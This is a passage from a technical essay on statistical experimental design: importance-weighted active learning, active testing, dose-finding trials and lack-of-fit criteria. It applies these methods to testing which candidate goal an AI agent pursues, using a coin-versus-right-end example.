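A Bayesian could object that the weights should be unnecessary because, according to the likelihood principle, the evidence in a set of results doesn't depend on why the experimenter chose those tests. Farquhar and colleagues report that MacKay dismissed the bias from selective sampling on these grounds in 1992. They reply that the principle is controversial and that using it here assumes a well-specified model.

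If the agent were pursuing the right end, the objection would be correct, and weighting would waste a lot of evidence. A hundred tests from the mixed design would give "right end" an average lead of about 230 bits under Bayes' rule. With the scaled weights, the lead would be only 4.4 bits, or odds of about 20 to 1. This loss of evidence is the drawback of using the weights to guard against the true goal being missing from the list.

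### Importance-weighted active learning

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, turn the weights into a complete procedure for choosing among candidates. Cases arrive one at a time from the target distribution, and for each one the learner:

1. computes a probability p from the case and the earlier results;
2. asks for the right answer with that probability, and otherwise skips the case;
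3. gives any answer it receives a weight of 1/p; and
4. picks the candidate with the lowest total weighted loss so far.

The stream of cases already follows the target distribution, so the weight only has to correct for skipping and doesn't include the target probability.

Suppose p never falls below some minimum p_min, the losses lie between 0 and 1, and there are K candidates. After T cases, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's estimated loss is within

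(√2 / p_min) × √[(ln K + ln(2/δ)) / T]

of its true loss. The learner therefore finds the best candidate in the end, even if all of them are wrong. This property is called consistency. The bound is inversely proportional to p_min, so with a minimum of 0.1 the same guarantee takes 100 times as many cases as with a minimum of 1.

Consistency here means finding the best candidate for the chosen target distribution. If that distribution gave the three tests equal shares, the experimenter could reweight the same record by 0.37, 5.6 and 9.5, and the verdict would again be "right end".

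Beygelzimer and colleagues also propose a rule for setting p, which they call loss-weighting. The learner keeps every candidate whose weighted loss is close enough to the lowest. It then sets p to the largest difference in loss that any answer could produce between two of the remaining candidates. With squared error, p is 0.8 for test A, 0.55 for C and 0 for B. Out of 100 situations from the target mix, the experimenter would run A about 4 times, C about 19 times and B never.

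This rule is far more efficient than mixing EIG with random tests. It needs about 90 runs for a 95% chance that "coin" is ahead, compared with about 230 random runs under the same loss. Nearly all of that saving comes from never running B. (The formal condition for discarding "right end" is much stricter, and would take around 175,000 situations to meet.)

Giving B a probability of zero biases the estimate of each candidate's own loss downward. Both estimates are too low by the same amount, so the difference between them is still right. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the rule keeps the best candidate throughout. Pure EIG is different because it also skips C, where the candidates disagree.

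This guarantee doesn't ensure that the learner will find an error that all the candidates share. In one of the paper's examples, most cases lie at a single point where the right answer is always 1, but every candidate predicts 0. The learner never asks about that point because the answer couldn't affect the candidates' ranking, and the paper counts this as a reduction in the labels needed.

A minimum probability is easy to add in practice. In one set of experiments, Beygelzimer and colleagues trained ten decision trees on the first tenth of the data and asked for an answer more often when the trees disagreed, but always with a probability of at least 0.1. On five standard data sets, the learner used between 40% and 82% of the answers. Compared with using all the answers, its error ranged from 3.1 percentage points lower to 0.8 points higher.

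### How much testing can be saved

An earlier algorithm, from *Agnostic Active Learning* (Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford, 2006), avoids weights by sampling at random within the region where the candidates disagree. The paper points out that a candidate can do badly on the cases the learner asks about and still be the best over the target distribution.

The A² algorithm repeatedly draws random cases from the disagreement region, in their target proportions, and computes upper and lower bounds on each candidate's error rate. It removes a candidate only if that candidate's lower bound is above the smallest upper bound. A round ends when the disagreement region has halved in size. The best candidate survives with high probability, and the algorithm never needs many more answers than ordinary random sampling.

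The possible saving in answers depends on the error rate η of the best candidate. Suppose the learner wants a candidate whose error is within ε of η. For thresholds on a line, Balcan and colleagues prove that the number of answers grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε if η is below ε/16. If η is larger than ε, the number grows roughly as η²/ε². Kääriäinen proved in 2006 that no algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case. Beygelzimer and colleagues strengthened his lower bound to dη²/ε², where d measures how flexible the set of candidates is. The corresponding bound for random sampling is dη/ε².

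For example, suppose the best candidate is wrong 10% of the time and the learner wants to be within one percentage point of that. Ignoring d and constant factors, active learning needs 100 answers and random sampling needs 1,000. If the best candidate is wrong 20% of the time, they need 400 and 2,000. The saving is proportionally smaller when the candidates are worse, which is also when an experimenter has more reason to worry about a missing goal. The same limit appears in *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010), where the number of answers includes a term equal to the best candidate's error rate times the number of cases.

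For a long time, the general upper bounds also contained factors such as the disagreement coefficient. Hanneke removed those factors from the leading term, so that term is now always smaller than the corresponding term for random sampling, by a factor proportional to the best candidate's error rate.

For some sets of candidates, A² can also pick one that is nearly the best using fewer answers than it would take to measure that candidate's error rate, a property Balcan and colleagues describe as almost contradictory. It can do this because it doesn't have to measure the errors that all the surviving candidates share.

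### When correcting the bias makes things worse

Farquhar and colleagues studied what happens when a learner has a fixed pool of cases and can use each only once. This would also apply to an agent that always behaves the same way in a given level, since running the level again would teach nothing. The ordinary weights are then wrong, because each choice changes what remains in the pool. For a pool of N cases, of which the learner selects M, they give the m-th selected case the weight

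v = 1 + [(N − M) / (N − m)] × [1 / ((N − m + 1)q) − 1]

where q is the probability with which the learner selected it from those left. If selection is uniform, or if M = N, every weight is 1.

They also show how to adapt a rule that always takes the highest-scoring case. The learner can choose a case uniformly at random with a small probability ε and follow the rule otherwise, as in the mixed design above. It can also turn the scores into probabilities, so that cases with low scores still have some chance of being chosen.

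The weights worked well for linear regression. The active learner chose too many unusual points, which distorted the unweighted line, but the weighted line was close to the one fitted to the whole pool. For neural networks with about 80,000 parameters that learned to classify images, the weights removed the bias in the estimated loss, often with less random variation, but networks trained with them did no better than those trained without them, and usually slightly worse.

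Farquhar and colleagues explain this by a second bias, overfitting. A flexible network fits its training cases better than new ones, so its training loss looks too low. Active learning selects hard cases, which makes the loss look too high. The two biases partly cancel, so removing only one can do harm. Farquhar and colleagues measured both and found that the overfitting bias was small for the linear regression but at least as large as the active learning bias for the networks.

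A short list of fixed goals has little room to overfit, so it should behave more like linear regression. The correction is less clearly helpful if the experimenter generates thousands of candidates or gives each goal many adjustable parameters.

### Measuring how well one candidate predicts

There is less reason to doubt the weights when the model under study stays fixed and the aim is only to measure its loss, because overfitting then plays no part. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the weights for this use. In *Active Testing* (2021), Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues developed the idea into a method for evaluating trained models with few labels.

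The ideal test would select each case with a probability proportional to the model's loss on it. The product of loss and weight would then be the same for every case, so a single label would give the exact average. Nobody knows the losses in advance, so Kossen and colleagues estimate them with a second model, the surrogate. They also give every case a minimum probability so that a bad estimate can't produce an enormous weight.

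For image classifiers trained on the full data sets, the method needed about a quarter as many labels as random selection on the simpler data sets and about half as many on the hardest. The choice of surrogate matters a lot. If the model is its own surrogate, the two sets of predictions never differ, so the method rarely selects the model's confident mistakes. In one experiment with little training data, this setup did worse than random selection. A random forest, a quite different kind of model, did best there because it made different mistakes.

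Kossen and colleagues also tried selecting cases by mutual information (EIG), which did worse than selecting them by the entropy of the model's predictions. Mutual information excludes noise that no further data could remove, but that noise still contributes to the loss.

The difference matters for test B. Suppose the experimenter wants to measure how well "coin" predicts over the target distribution and uses the candidate's own predictions to estimate its loss. The expected loss is then 0.47 bits each for tests A and B and 0.72 bits for C. After multiplying by the target shares, B gets half of the runs, C gets 45% and A gets 4%, whereas EIG gives B no runs. The measured loss of "coin" would approach 2.05 bits, compared with the average of 0.56 bits implied by its own predictions, and most of that gap comes from B.

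Researchers have since adapted active testing to language models, where each label may require an expensive run or a careful human judgment. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) builds the surrogate by putting labelled examples in a language model's prompt, so the surrogate needs no training. The researchers find that it can be smaller than the model under evaluation and doesn't need updating as labels come in. They also estimate the result's error from a single active testing run, so an evaluator can tell whether the method is working.

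*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) argues that earlier methods suit classification better than long generated answers. It adds that many of them need retraining or access to a model's internal values, which commercial services generally don't provide. Its own method needs no training and gives unbiased estimates. On several language and multimodal benchmarks, the method came close to an ideal version of Neyman allocation.

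Both papers measure performance on a fixed pool of tasks. An experimenter could use the same methods to measure how badly a candidate goal predicts behaviour, but the pool would have to contain situations like B.

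## Dose finding with a wrong model

Since 1990, cancer researchers have had an adaptive method that finds the right dose under fairly mild conditions, even though they expect its model to be wrong. They use it in phase I trials, which look for the dose of a new drug to use in later trials. A higher dose of most cancer drugs is more likely to help but also more likely to cause serious side effects, so researchers look for the maximum tolerated dose (MTD). In practice, this is the dose, from a short list, whose toxicity rate (the share of patients with serious side effects) is closest to a chosen target. *A web tool for designing and conducting phase I trials* gives the usual targets as 20% to 33%.

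O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher proposed the continual reassessment method (CRM) in *Continual reassessment method* (1990). They argued that these trials should aim to find the dose with the target toxicity rate, and that the shape of the whole dose–toxicity curve is of little interest. They also argued that each patient should get the dose that currently looks closest to the target rate.

### One curve, one unknown

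The experimenter first writes down a guess pᵢ for the toxicity rate at each dose i. Statisticians call these guesses the skeleton. A common version of the model then has a single unknown, the power a:

toxicity rate at dose i = pᵢ^a

Increasing *a* lowers the estimated rate for every dose. After each patient or small group, the experimenter estimates *a* from all the results so far and gives the next patient the dose whose estimated rate is closest to the target. At the end of the trial, the experimenter recommends the dose that one more patient would have received.

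*Continual Reassessment and Related Dose-Finding Designs* (O'Quigley and Conaway, 2010) describes a simulated trial with six doses and a target rate of 20% for serious side effects. Dose 2 was the right choice, with a true rate of 22%, but the skeleton put its rate at 7%. The first nine patients entered in groups of three, at doses 1, 2 and 3. Nobody had serious side effects at the first two doses, but two of the three patients at dose 3 did. The fitted power was then 0.715, which gave estimated rates of 10%, 15% and 32% for the three doses. Dose 2 was closest to the target, so all seven remaining patients received it. The final estimate for dose 2 was 21%, but its 90% confidence interval ran from 7% to 39%.

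### Wrong about the neighbours, right about the dose

Suppose the target is 0.25, the skeleton is (0.05, 0.12, 0.25, 0.40, 0.55) and the true rates are (0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.60). Dose 4 is the right one because its true rate equals the target. No single power reproduces all five true rates, so the fitted curve depends on which doses the patients received. The table shows what happens when nearly all the results come from one dose.

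| Dose tested | True rate | Fitted power | Estimate for dose 3 | Estimate for dose 4 | Estimate for dose 5 | Next dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 1.31 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.41 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1.66 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 3 |

When the trial is at dose 4, the model is somewhat wrong about dose 3 and badly wrong about dose 5, where it predicts 40% and the truth is 60%. Neither error matters, because both estimates are further from the target than the estimate for dose 4. From dose 3, the trial moves up to dose 4. From dose 5, it moves down too far, to dose 3, and then back up to dose 4.

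It helps that the patients end up at one dose. If half of them received dose 4 and half dose 5, the fitted power would approach 1.18, giving estimates of 0.20 for dose 3 and 0.34 for dose 4. The experimenter would then recommend dose 3, even with unlimited data and half the patients at the right dose. A curve with one unknown can't match the true rates at both doses, so accurate results from dose 5 distort the estimate for dose 4.

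An experimenter who chose doses by expected information gain (EIG) about the power would also end up testing only dose 4, because it happens to be the most informative. With a target of 0.25, this would lead to the right recommendation. With a target of one third, dose 4 would still be the right choice, but the estimated toxicity rates from testing it are 0.25 for dose 4 and 0.40 for dose 5, and 0.40 is closer to the target. The experimenter would therefore recommend dose 5, which is toxic to 60% of patients, while continuing to test dose 4.

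CRM would give dose 5 to the next patient. Side effects at that dose would soon lower the fitted power and bring the trial back to dose 4. The trial would never settle completely on dose 4, but about 96% of patients would receive it in the long run. CRM always tests the dose it currently recommends, so the data tend to reveal when a recommendation is bad.

### Conditions for settling on the right dose

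Shen and O'Quigley proved in 1996 that a version of CRM based on maximum likelihood converges to the MTD under certain conditions, even if the curve is wrong. In *Convergence of Nonparametric Long-Memory Dose-Finding Designs* (2009), Oron, Azriel and Hoff explain the most restrictive condition, which is that every dose must "nominate" the MTD. When the curve is fitted exactly to the true rate at one dose, that dose nominates the dose whose fitted rate is closest to the target. The five-dose example fails this condition because dose 5 nominates dose 3.

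Cheung and Chappell suggested in 2002 that a weaker condition might be enough. The MTD must nominate itself, every lower dose must nominate a dose above itself, and every higher dose must nominate one below itself. Azriel later proved that this condition is enough, and the example meets it.

Cheung and Chappell's approach also leads to an indifference interval, which *TRAFIC*, the analysis plan for a rheumatoid arthritis trial, defines as the range in which the chosen dose's toxicity rate will eventually fall, given enough patients. With the skeleton above, the trial can settle on a dose in the middle of the list only if that dose's true rate is between about 0.18 and 0.32. Only dose 4 is in that range. If dose 3 had a true rate of 0.19 instead of 0.10, data from dose 3 would also lead the model to recommend dose 3, and the trial could settle on either dose depending on early results. This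 is the self-confirming regime again, but the error is limited because dose 3's toxicity rate would be within six percentage points of the target.

### Why no design can always settle correctly

A better curve or rule can't remove this risk entirely. Azriel, Mandel and Rinott (2010) prove in *The Treatment Versus Experimentation Dilemma in Dose-finding Studies* that no design is certain to settle on the MTD for every possible set of toxicity rates that increase with dose.

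Two drugs can have the same toxicity rates except at dose 3, so that the MTD is dose 2 for the first drug and dose 3 for the second. A design that works for the first drug eventually settles on dose 2 for good. The results that led it there could also have occurred with the second drug, though perhaps with a different probability. From then on the design tests only dose 2, where the drugs are equally toxic, so no later result can show which drug it is. The design therefore has some chance of settling on dose 2 with the second drug, for which the right dose is 3.

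The result applies to any method that always gives the next patient the dose it currently estimates to be the MTD. Azriel and colleagues call this a dilemma between treatment and experimentation, because giving each patient the dose that seems best conflicts with learning for certain which dose is best.

The solution is to keep testing two doses. A design that Mukerjee proposed in 1981 treats patients in pairs, one at a dose with an estimated toxicity rate below the target and one at the next dose up. Azriel and colleagues show that its estimate converges to the MTD as long as toxicity rises with dose, whatever the shape of the curve. They also describe a randomised version that gives the second dose less and less often, so that the chance of treating a patient at the MTD approaches 1.

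In their simulations, CRM did about as well as Mukerjee's design when CRM's convergence condition held. After 50 patients, CRM found the right dose in 59% of trials and Mukerjee's design in 62%, but CRM treated 44% of patients at that dose and Mukerjee's design 37.5%. On a much flatter curve, where the rates rose only from 10% to 30% over six doses, CRM found the right dose in 27% of trials and Mukerjee's design in 34%.

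### Working without a curve

Interval designs choose doses without using a curve. The experimenter repeats the current dose as long as its observed toxicity rate stays within a range around the target, such as 0.2 to 0.4 for a target of 0.3. If the rate is below the range, the next patient gets the next dose up, and if it is above the range, the next dose down. Oron and colleagues prove that this converges to the MTD if the MTD is the only dose with a true rate in the range. If several doses have true rates in the range, the trial settles on one of them, and if none does, it usually ends up alternating between the two doses with true rates just below and just above the range. In 5,000 randomly generated scenarios, the conditions for interval designs held far more often than those of Shen and O'Quigley.

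Up-and-down designs are simpler still, because they use only the most recent results. One version treats two patients at a time, raising the dose for the next pair if neither has serious side effects and lowering it otherwise. It never settles on one dose, but it most often uses doses that cause serious side effects in about 29% of patients.

Oron and Hoff (2012), in *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs*, compared the three approaches in simulated trials with 32 patients, six doses and a target of 30%. The table gives the percentage of trials that selected the right dose.

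| Right dose | CRM | Interval design | Up-and-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 |
| 2 | 47.4 | 53.2 | 51.2 |
| 3 | 67.5 | 67.1 | 63.0 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 46.2 | 48.4 |
| 5 | 47.2 | 42.6 | 45.0 |
| 6 | 29.3 | 48.5 | 54.6 |

The averages are nearly the same, at 52%, 54% and 54%. In the last row, CRM's convergence condition fails. Doubling the number of patients from 16 to 32 raised CRM's success rate there only from 26% to 29%, while the up-and-down design's rose from 32% to 55%. CRM's prior also mattered a lot there, as two other priors gave success rates of 7% and 41%.

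Oron and Hoff also found that CRM trials that settled early were no more accurate than the rest. About half of the trials settled early, meaning that five groups in a row had received the same dose by the eighth group. When they gave CRM the same 32 simulated patients in a different order, the number treated at the right dose varied almost as much as it did with new patients. We can therefore infer little from the convergence theorems about a trial of ordinary size.

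Even so, CRM may be a clear improvement on common practice. The usual protocol, known as 3+3, treats patients in groups of three under fixed rules. In *Assessment of various continual reassessment method models*, James, Symeonides and colleagues (2021) re-analysed a real trial using CRM with six different skeletons. They report that, with each skeleton, fewer patients than under 3+3 would have received doses that were too low or too toxic.

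How the newer designs compare depends on how researchers set up each design. *A comparison of model-free phase I dose escalation designs*, which studies two-drug combinations, notes that the choice of priors and intervals substantially affects how the doses change. It therefore calibrates all the designs by the same criterion before comparing them. Drug combinations are also harder than single drugs because the order of toxicity is only partly known. A high dose of one drug with a low dose of the other may be more or less toxic than the reverse.

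### When a second parameter hurts

O'Quigley and Conaway argue that adding a second parameter to correct the one-parameter curve can make things worse. Once nearly all the patients receive the same dose, the results determine only the toxicity rate at that dose. Many two-parameter curves, some steep and some shallow, match that rate but give different estimates for the neighbouring doses. A Bayesian prior can hide the problem at first, but the method may behave erratically as the prior's influence fades. In *Dose-escalation designs in oncology*, Shu and O'Quigley dispute a claim that two parameters work better, which they say rests on three contrived situations.

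However, a real trial that Oron and Hoff describe shows that one parameter can be too few early on. The trial had 15 doses. None of the first 16 patients, who received doses 1 to 4, had serious side effects. The researchers then skipped to dose 7, where both patients had serious side effects, but the one-parameter model recommended going up to dose 9. The researchers stopped the trial, switched to a two-parameter model and a more cautious decision rule, and continued at dose 6, where two of nine patients had serious side effects. They made both changes at once, so it's unclear how much the second parameter helped.

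The disagreement is partly about which doses the data come from. O'Quigley and Conaway show that if the experimenter keeps randomising patients between two neighbouring doses, a second parameter becomes useful and lets the model estimate the rates at both doses correctly.

### A local question about an agent

Dose finding can tolerate a wrong model because it only has to identify which dose has a toxicity rate near the target. The experimenter also knows the order of the doses, so even a poor estimate usually shows whether to raise or lower the dose. Patients receive the dose that the method recommends, so the data accumulate at the doses where the estimate needs to be accurate.

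Inferring a goal is usually much harder in all these respects. "Right end" is a claim about what the agent does across the whole target distribution. Tests A, B and C have no natural order, so a surprising result on A doesn't show whether to try B or C next. An experimenter who maximises EIG keeps running A, even if the conclusion matters most in levels without the bright texture.

A narrower question is how long a detour the agent will make. In test C, the coin and the texture lie on a detour, and the experimenter could build versions with detours of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 steps to find the length at which the agent takes the detour about half the time. The agent should take longer detours less often, which is easy to check. The experimenter could lengthen the detour each time the agent takes it and shorten it each time the agent doesn't. Unlike a dose-finding trial, this test has no patients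 to protect, so the experimenter has no reason to settle on a single length.

This would work without a list of candidate goals and give a useful fact about the agent whatever its goal is. It wouldn't show whether the agent makes the detour for the coin or for the texture. The answer would also hold only for levels like the ones tested. In levels without the texture, the agent might not take even the shortest detour.

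## Combining discrimination with tests for lack of fit

Statisticians who fit curves often design an experiment both to estimate the curve and to find out whether it has the wrong shape. A score that serves both purposes can give an experimenter a reason to run test B, on which "coin" and "right end" give the same wrong prediction.

### Estimating noise from repeated tests

A fitted curve almost never passes exactly through noisy results, so the experimenter has to judge whether the gaps are larger than noise alone would produce. Repeated runs at the same setting differ only by noise, so their spread, which statisticians call pure error, measures the noise whatever the true curve is.

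Suppose n runs use t different settings and the curve has p coefficients. The sum of the squared gaps between the results and the curve then splits into two parts. The pure-error sum comes from the spread of repeated results around their own average, and the lack-of-fit sum comes from the distance between those averages and the curve. The test compares them:

F = [lack-of-fit sum / (t − p)] / [pure-error sum / (n − t)]

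If the curve has the right shape, F should be near 1. A much larger value is evidence of lack of fit.

A test for lack of fit needs repeated runs (Mylona, Gilmour and Goos, 2020, *Optimal Blocked and Split-Plot Designs Ensuring Precise Pure-Error Estimation of the Variance*), but most optimal designs include few or none, according to *Split-Plot and Multi-Stratum Designs for Statistical Inference*. The test also needs more distinct settings than the model has coefficients. For example, a straight line has two coefficients, so tests at only x = 0 and x = 1 can't show that the line is wrong, however many times they are repeated.

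### Which designs can reveal a missing term

The chance of detecting a wrong shape depends on a quantity called the noncentrality parameter. If the curve lacks a single term with coefficient β, and the noise has standard deviation σ, it is

δ = β²L / σ²

L depends only on the tests. It is the sum of squares that remains after approximating the missing term as closely as possible with the fitted terms at the tested settings. For example, suppose the fitted curve is a line and the missing term is x². Tests at 0 and 1 give L = 0, because x² equals x at both. Drawing n tests uniformly at random between 0 and 1 gives about n/180, and putting a quarter of them at each end and half in the middle gives n/64.

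If the truth is y = x² and σ = 0.1, twelve tests in that last arrangement have about a 97% chance of detecting the curvature at the 5% significance level. If σ is 0.2, the chance falls to about one half. But the estimated slope has twice the variance it would have with all the tests at the ends.

With several missing terms, let P be a matrix with a row for each run and a column for each fitted term, and let Q be the same for the missing terms. Then δ = β′Lβ/σ², where β lists the missing coefficients and

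L = Q′Q − Q′P(P′P)⁻¹P′Q

The experimenter controls L but doesn't know β. In 1978, Jones and Mitchell proposed two design criteria that deal with this by fixing the size of the departure and considering all its possible shapes. One maximizes the smallest noncentrality over those shapes, and the other maximizes the average.

With yes/no results, a candidate's probability m determines how much chance variation to expect, so the experimenter needs repeats only to estimate the true rate f. After n runs, the noncentrality is n(f − m)²/[m(1 − m)]. For "right end" this is 5.4n on test B and 0.44n on test A, so a run of B is about twelve times as useful for exposing the misfit. The runs have to be independent, so an agent that always behaves the same way in an identical level has to be tested on levels that differ in details irrelevant to the test.

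### Primary and potential terms

In 1994, DuMouchel and Jones divided a model's terms into primary terms, which the experimenter will fit, and potential terms, which might matter but probably have small coefficients. The potential coefficients get a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation τσ. The experimenter then chooses the tests that maximise

|P′P| × |L + I/τ²|

where the bars denote a determinant and I is the identity matrix. The first factor measures how precisely the tests estimate the primary terms. Maximising it alone gives the standard D-optimal design. The second factor grows with the ability to detect potential terms, and it works even when there are too few runs to estimate them all.

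Goos, Kobilinsky and colleagues (2005), in *Model-robust and model-sensitive designs*, made the balance adjustable and added protection against bias. With p primary and q potential terms, they minimise

(1/p) log|(P′P)⁻¹| + (α₂/q) log|(L + I/τ²)⁻¹| + (α₃/q) log|A′A + I|

where A = (P′P)⁻¹P′Q shows how much each potential term would distort each primary coefficient. The weight α₂ is for detecting misfit and α₃ is for limiting the harm it does. Setting α₂ = q/p and α₃ = 0 gives the criterion of DuMouchel and Jones.

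These weights can change during an experiment. *Two-stage designs robust to model uncertainty* (Ruggoo and Vandebroek, 2003) uses α₂ = 20 and α₃ = 0 for the first half of the runs, then α₂ = 0 and α₃ = 10 for the second. In one simulation, the experimenter planned to fit a model with two inputs and no squared terms, but the true model included one squared term. The D-optimal design put all 16 runs at the four corners of the square of possible inputs, where each squared term equals 1 and can't be distinguished from the constant term. After eight runs of the two-stage design, the probability of the true model had risen from 0.14 to 0.93. The finished design left almost no bias from the missing term, but a summary measure of the coefficients' variance was about 80% larger than for the D-optimal design. The true model was one of the four under consideration, so the simulation doesn't show what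 happens when all four are wrong.

### The value of repeats

A design that leaves the noise poorly known also leaves the coefficients uncertain. Gilmour and Trinca (2012), in *Optimum design of experiments for statistical inference*, therefore include the noise estimate in the criterion. They minimise

F^p × |(P′P)⁻¹|

where F is an upper percentile, such as the 95th, of the F-distribution with p and d degrees of freedom, and d = n − t is the number of repeats. For a single coefficient, F is 161 with one repeat, 18.5 with two, 6.6 with five and 4.4 with eighteen. The first few repeats are therefore worth far more than later ones.

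*Optimal response surface designs in the presence of model contamination* (Egorova and Gilmour, 2022) combines this criterion with one for detecting misfit and one for keeping the total error in the coefficients low. It first divides each design's performance on a criterion by the best achievable, which gives an efficiency between 0 and 100%. It then maximises the product of the three efficiencies, each raised to the power of its weight. The table shows four of the paper's designs for 40 runs, with five inputs, 21 primary terms, 30 potential terms and τ = 1.

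| Criterion | Repeats | Settings beyond the 21 needed | Precision (%) | Detecting misfit (%) | Low total error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 18 | 1 | 100 | 48 | 91 |
| Detecting misfit only | 8 | 11 | 44 | 100 | 55 |
| Low total error only | 0 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| All three equally | 10 | 9 | 79 | 84 | 93 |

The equal-weight design does fairly well on all three, though no design does very well on both precision and detection. The result depends on τ. When Egorova and Gilmour assumed a prior variance 30 times smaller for the potential terms, the precision-only design was 94% efficient at detecting misfit, although it still had only one setting to spare. Probably no design would detect such small departures well, so the designs score almost equally.

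Egorova and Gilmour also designed an experiment for a company that tested slightly lower doses of three animal food supplements on 36 cages of animals. The design allowed for a difference between two groups of cages and left 14 degrees of freedom for pure error and 11 for lack of fit. Compared with the best designs found for each purpose under the same practical restrictions, its efficiency was 93% for precision, 98% for detecting misfit and 101% for total error. The last figure is above 100% because the search doesn't always find the best design. They say that the experiment led to useful conclusions, but its details are confidential.

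### Expected Discriminatory Information

Polynomial terms have no obvious counterpart in a list of goals, so a more general measure is useful. Catanach and Das propose the Expected Discriminatory Information (EDI), which measures how well a test should expose a wrong model, whereas their EGIG measures whether the wrong model still leads to the right answer. If an alternative gives result y the probability p*(y), and the model gives it m̄(y), then

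EDI = Σ p*(y) log₂ [p*(y) / m̄(y)]

This is the KL divergence of the model's prediction from the alternative's. It is also the expected logarithm of the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the results under the alternative divided by their probability under the model. Because EDI compares only predictions about data, the two models can have completely different unknowns.

Catanach and Das demonstrate EDI on a system of springs, dampers and weights. The experimenter's model has one moving weight, but the real system has a second one attached to the first. A sensor records some combination of the first weight's position and velocity. Measuring velocity alone gave the highest expected information gain (EIG), while measuring a combination had a lower EIG but was better at revealing the second weight. Catanach and Das averaged EDI over a range of stiffnesses for the spring on the far side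 of the second weight, rather than assume that the experimenter knew the real system.

### A compound score for goals

For goal inference, a compound score could be

score = (1 − λ) × EIG + λ × EDI

where λ lies between 0 and 1. The alternative can be the better version of "none of these", which gives each test its own unknown success rate and so starts with a prediction of 0.5. The pooled prediction of "coin" and "right end" at equal priors is 0.5 on test A, 0.9 on B and 0.55 on C, so the EDI is 0 for A, 0.74 bits for B and 0.01 bits for C.

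The score for A is 0.531(1 − λ) and the score for B is 0.737λ. The experimenter therefore starts with B if λ is above 0.42, and with A otherwise.

A smaller λ only delays the switch to B. As one candidate becomes more probable, the EIG of A falls towards zero, but the EDI of B doesn't change until the experimenter runs B.

| Results on A so far | EIG of A | EDI of A | EDI of B | B has the highest score if λ is above |
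|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.531 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| One right | 0.211 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Two rights | 0.030 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Seven rights, three lefts | 0.0004 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.001 |

Even a very small weight λ on misfit stops the experimenter from repeating test A endlessly. With λ = 0.3, the experimenter runs A once and then switches to B, whatever the result. With λ = 0.1, the switch comes after an average of 3.4 runs, and with λ = 0.01, after about six.

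The opposite problem is that the experimenter would then keep running B to confirm a misfit they already know about. After one right and four lefts on B, the Bayes factor is about 370 to 1 against the shared prediction, which should be enough to reject it. But the EDI of B has risen to 1.55 bits, because the alternative now predicts mostly lefts, and it approaches 1.97 bits with more runs. If the shared prediction were right, the EDI would fall to 0.03 bits after nine rights and one left. The score therefore needs a rule for stopping once the Bayes factor is large enough.

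### Choosing λ

When λ is small, it can be read approximately as the probability that the true goal is missing. With λ = 0.1, the compound score of B is 0.074 bits, while its EIG is 0.062 bits if the list includes "none of these" with a prior of 0.1. The two scores differ more for larger values of λ, because EIG can't exceed the existing uncertainty about which candidate is right, whereas EDI has no upper limit. A λ of 0.42 is therefore a judgment about how much evidence of misfit is worth and shouldn't be read as a 42% chance of misfit.

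The threshold also depends on how many runs the experimenter scores at once. For batches of five runs of one test, the EIG of A is 0.96 bits and can't exceed 1 bit, while the EDI of B is 4.2 bits. The experimenter would then choose B if λ were above 0.20 instead of 0.42.

Multiplying efficiencies, as Egorova and Gilmour do, avoids this dependence on units. But the EIG of B is zero, so a product would never select B by itself. The product works better for choosing a mixed batch. With equal exponents, the best ten-run batch is three runs of A and seven of B.

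In *Experimental Designs for Model Discrimination*, Pukelsheim and Rosenberger describe two other approaches. One is to add the best extra tests to an existing plan, and the other is to optimise one aim while requiring a minimum efficiency for the rest. A minimum may be easier to justify than a value of λ. Three runs of A have an EIG of 0.86 bits out of a possible 1 bit, so an experimenter who requires at least 0.8 bits could use the other seven runs to look for misfit.

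There is no correct set of weights. Egorova (2017), in *Optimal Design of Experiments for Multiple Objectives*, calls the choice arbitrary and suggests comparing the designs that several sets produce. One option, based on the two-stage design of Ruggoo and Vandebroek, is to start with a high λ and lower it later. This seems sensible for goals too, since there is little point in separating two candidates before finding out whether either of them fits. With a low fixed λ, the experimenter starts looking for misfit only when they have nearly settled on a winner.

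### Whether the alternative has to be right

One objection is that a misfit criterion needs its own alternative, which could be as wrong as the candidates. The choice of alternative does matter, since a design meant to detect a quadratic can miss a narrow bump.

But the alternative doesn't have to be right to show that the candidates are wrong. If the alternative were the agent's true rate on test B, which is 20% right, one right and four lefts would give a Bayes factor of 910 to 1. The uniform alternative, which treats every rate as equally likely, gives 370 to 1. In a hundred runs with 20 rights, it gives only 3.3 bits less evidence than the 197 bits from the true rate. It also leads to the same choice of test, B. With the agent's true behaviour as the alternative, the EDI at equal priors would be 0.12 bits for A, 1.97 for B and 0.07 for C.

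The uniform alternative still gives no way to rank untried tests that have the same pooled prediction, but potential terms could help. The experimenter could list seven features of a level, such as the texture, the background and the colour of the coin, and treat the effect of changing each one as a potential term. A standard factorial design can estimate all seven effects from eight kinds of level if the effects are additive. The experimenter would only have to include the texture among the features to change, not guess a goal that involves it.

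## Noticing that no candidate goal fits

Robotics researchers face the problem of a missing goal when a robot has to work out what a person wants. The robot has a list of things the person might care about, but the person may care about something else. The inference is the same as when an experimenter tests an agent, with the robot as the experimenter and the person as the agent.

### The rationality parameter

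The usual competence model here is the noisily rational (or Boltzmann) model, a form of the maximum entropy model. It gives each option a probability of

P(option) = e^(β × reward of option) / Σ e^(β × reward of each option)

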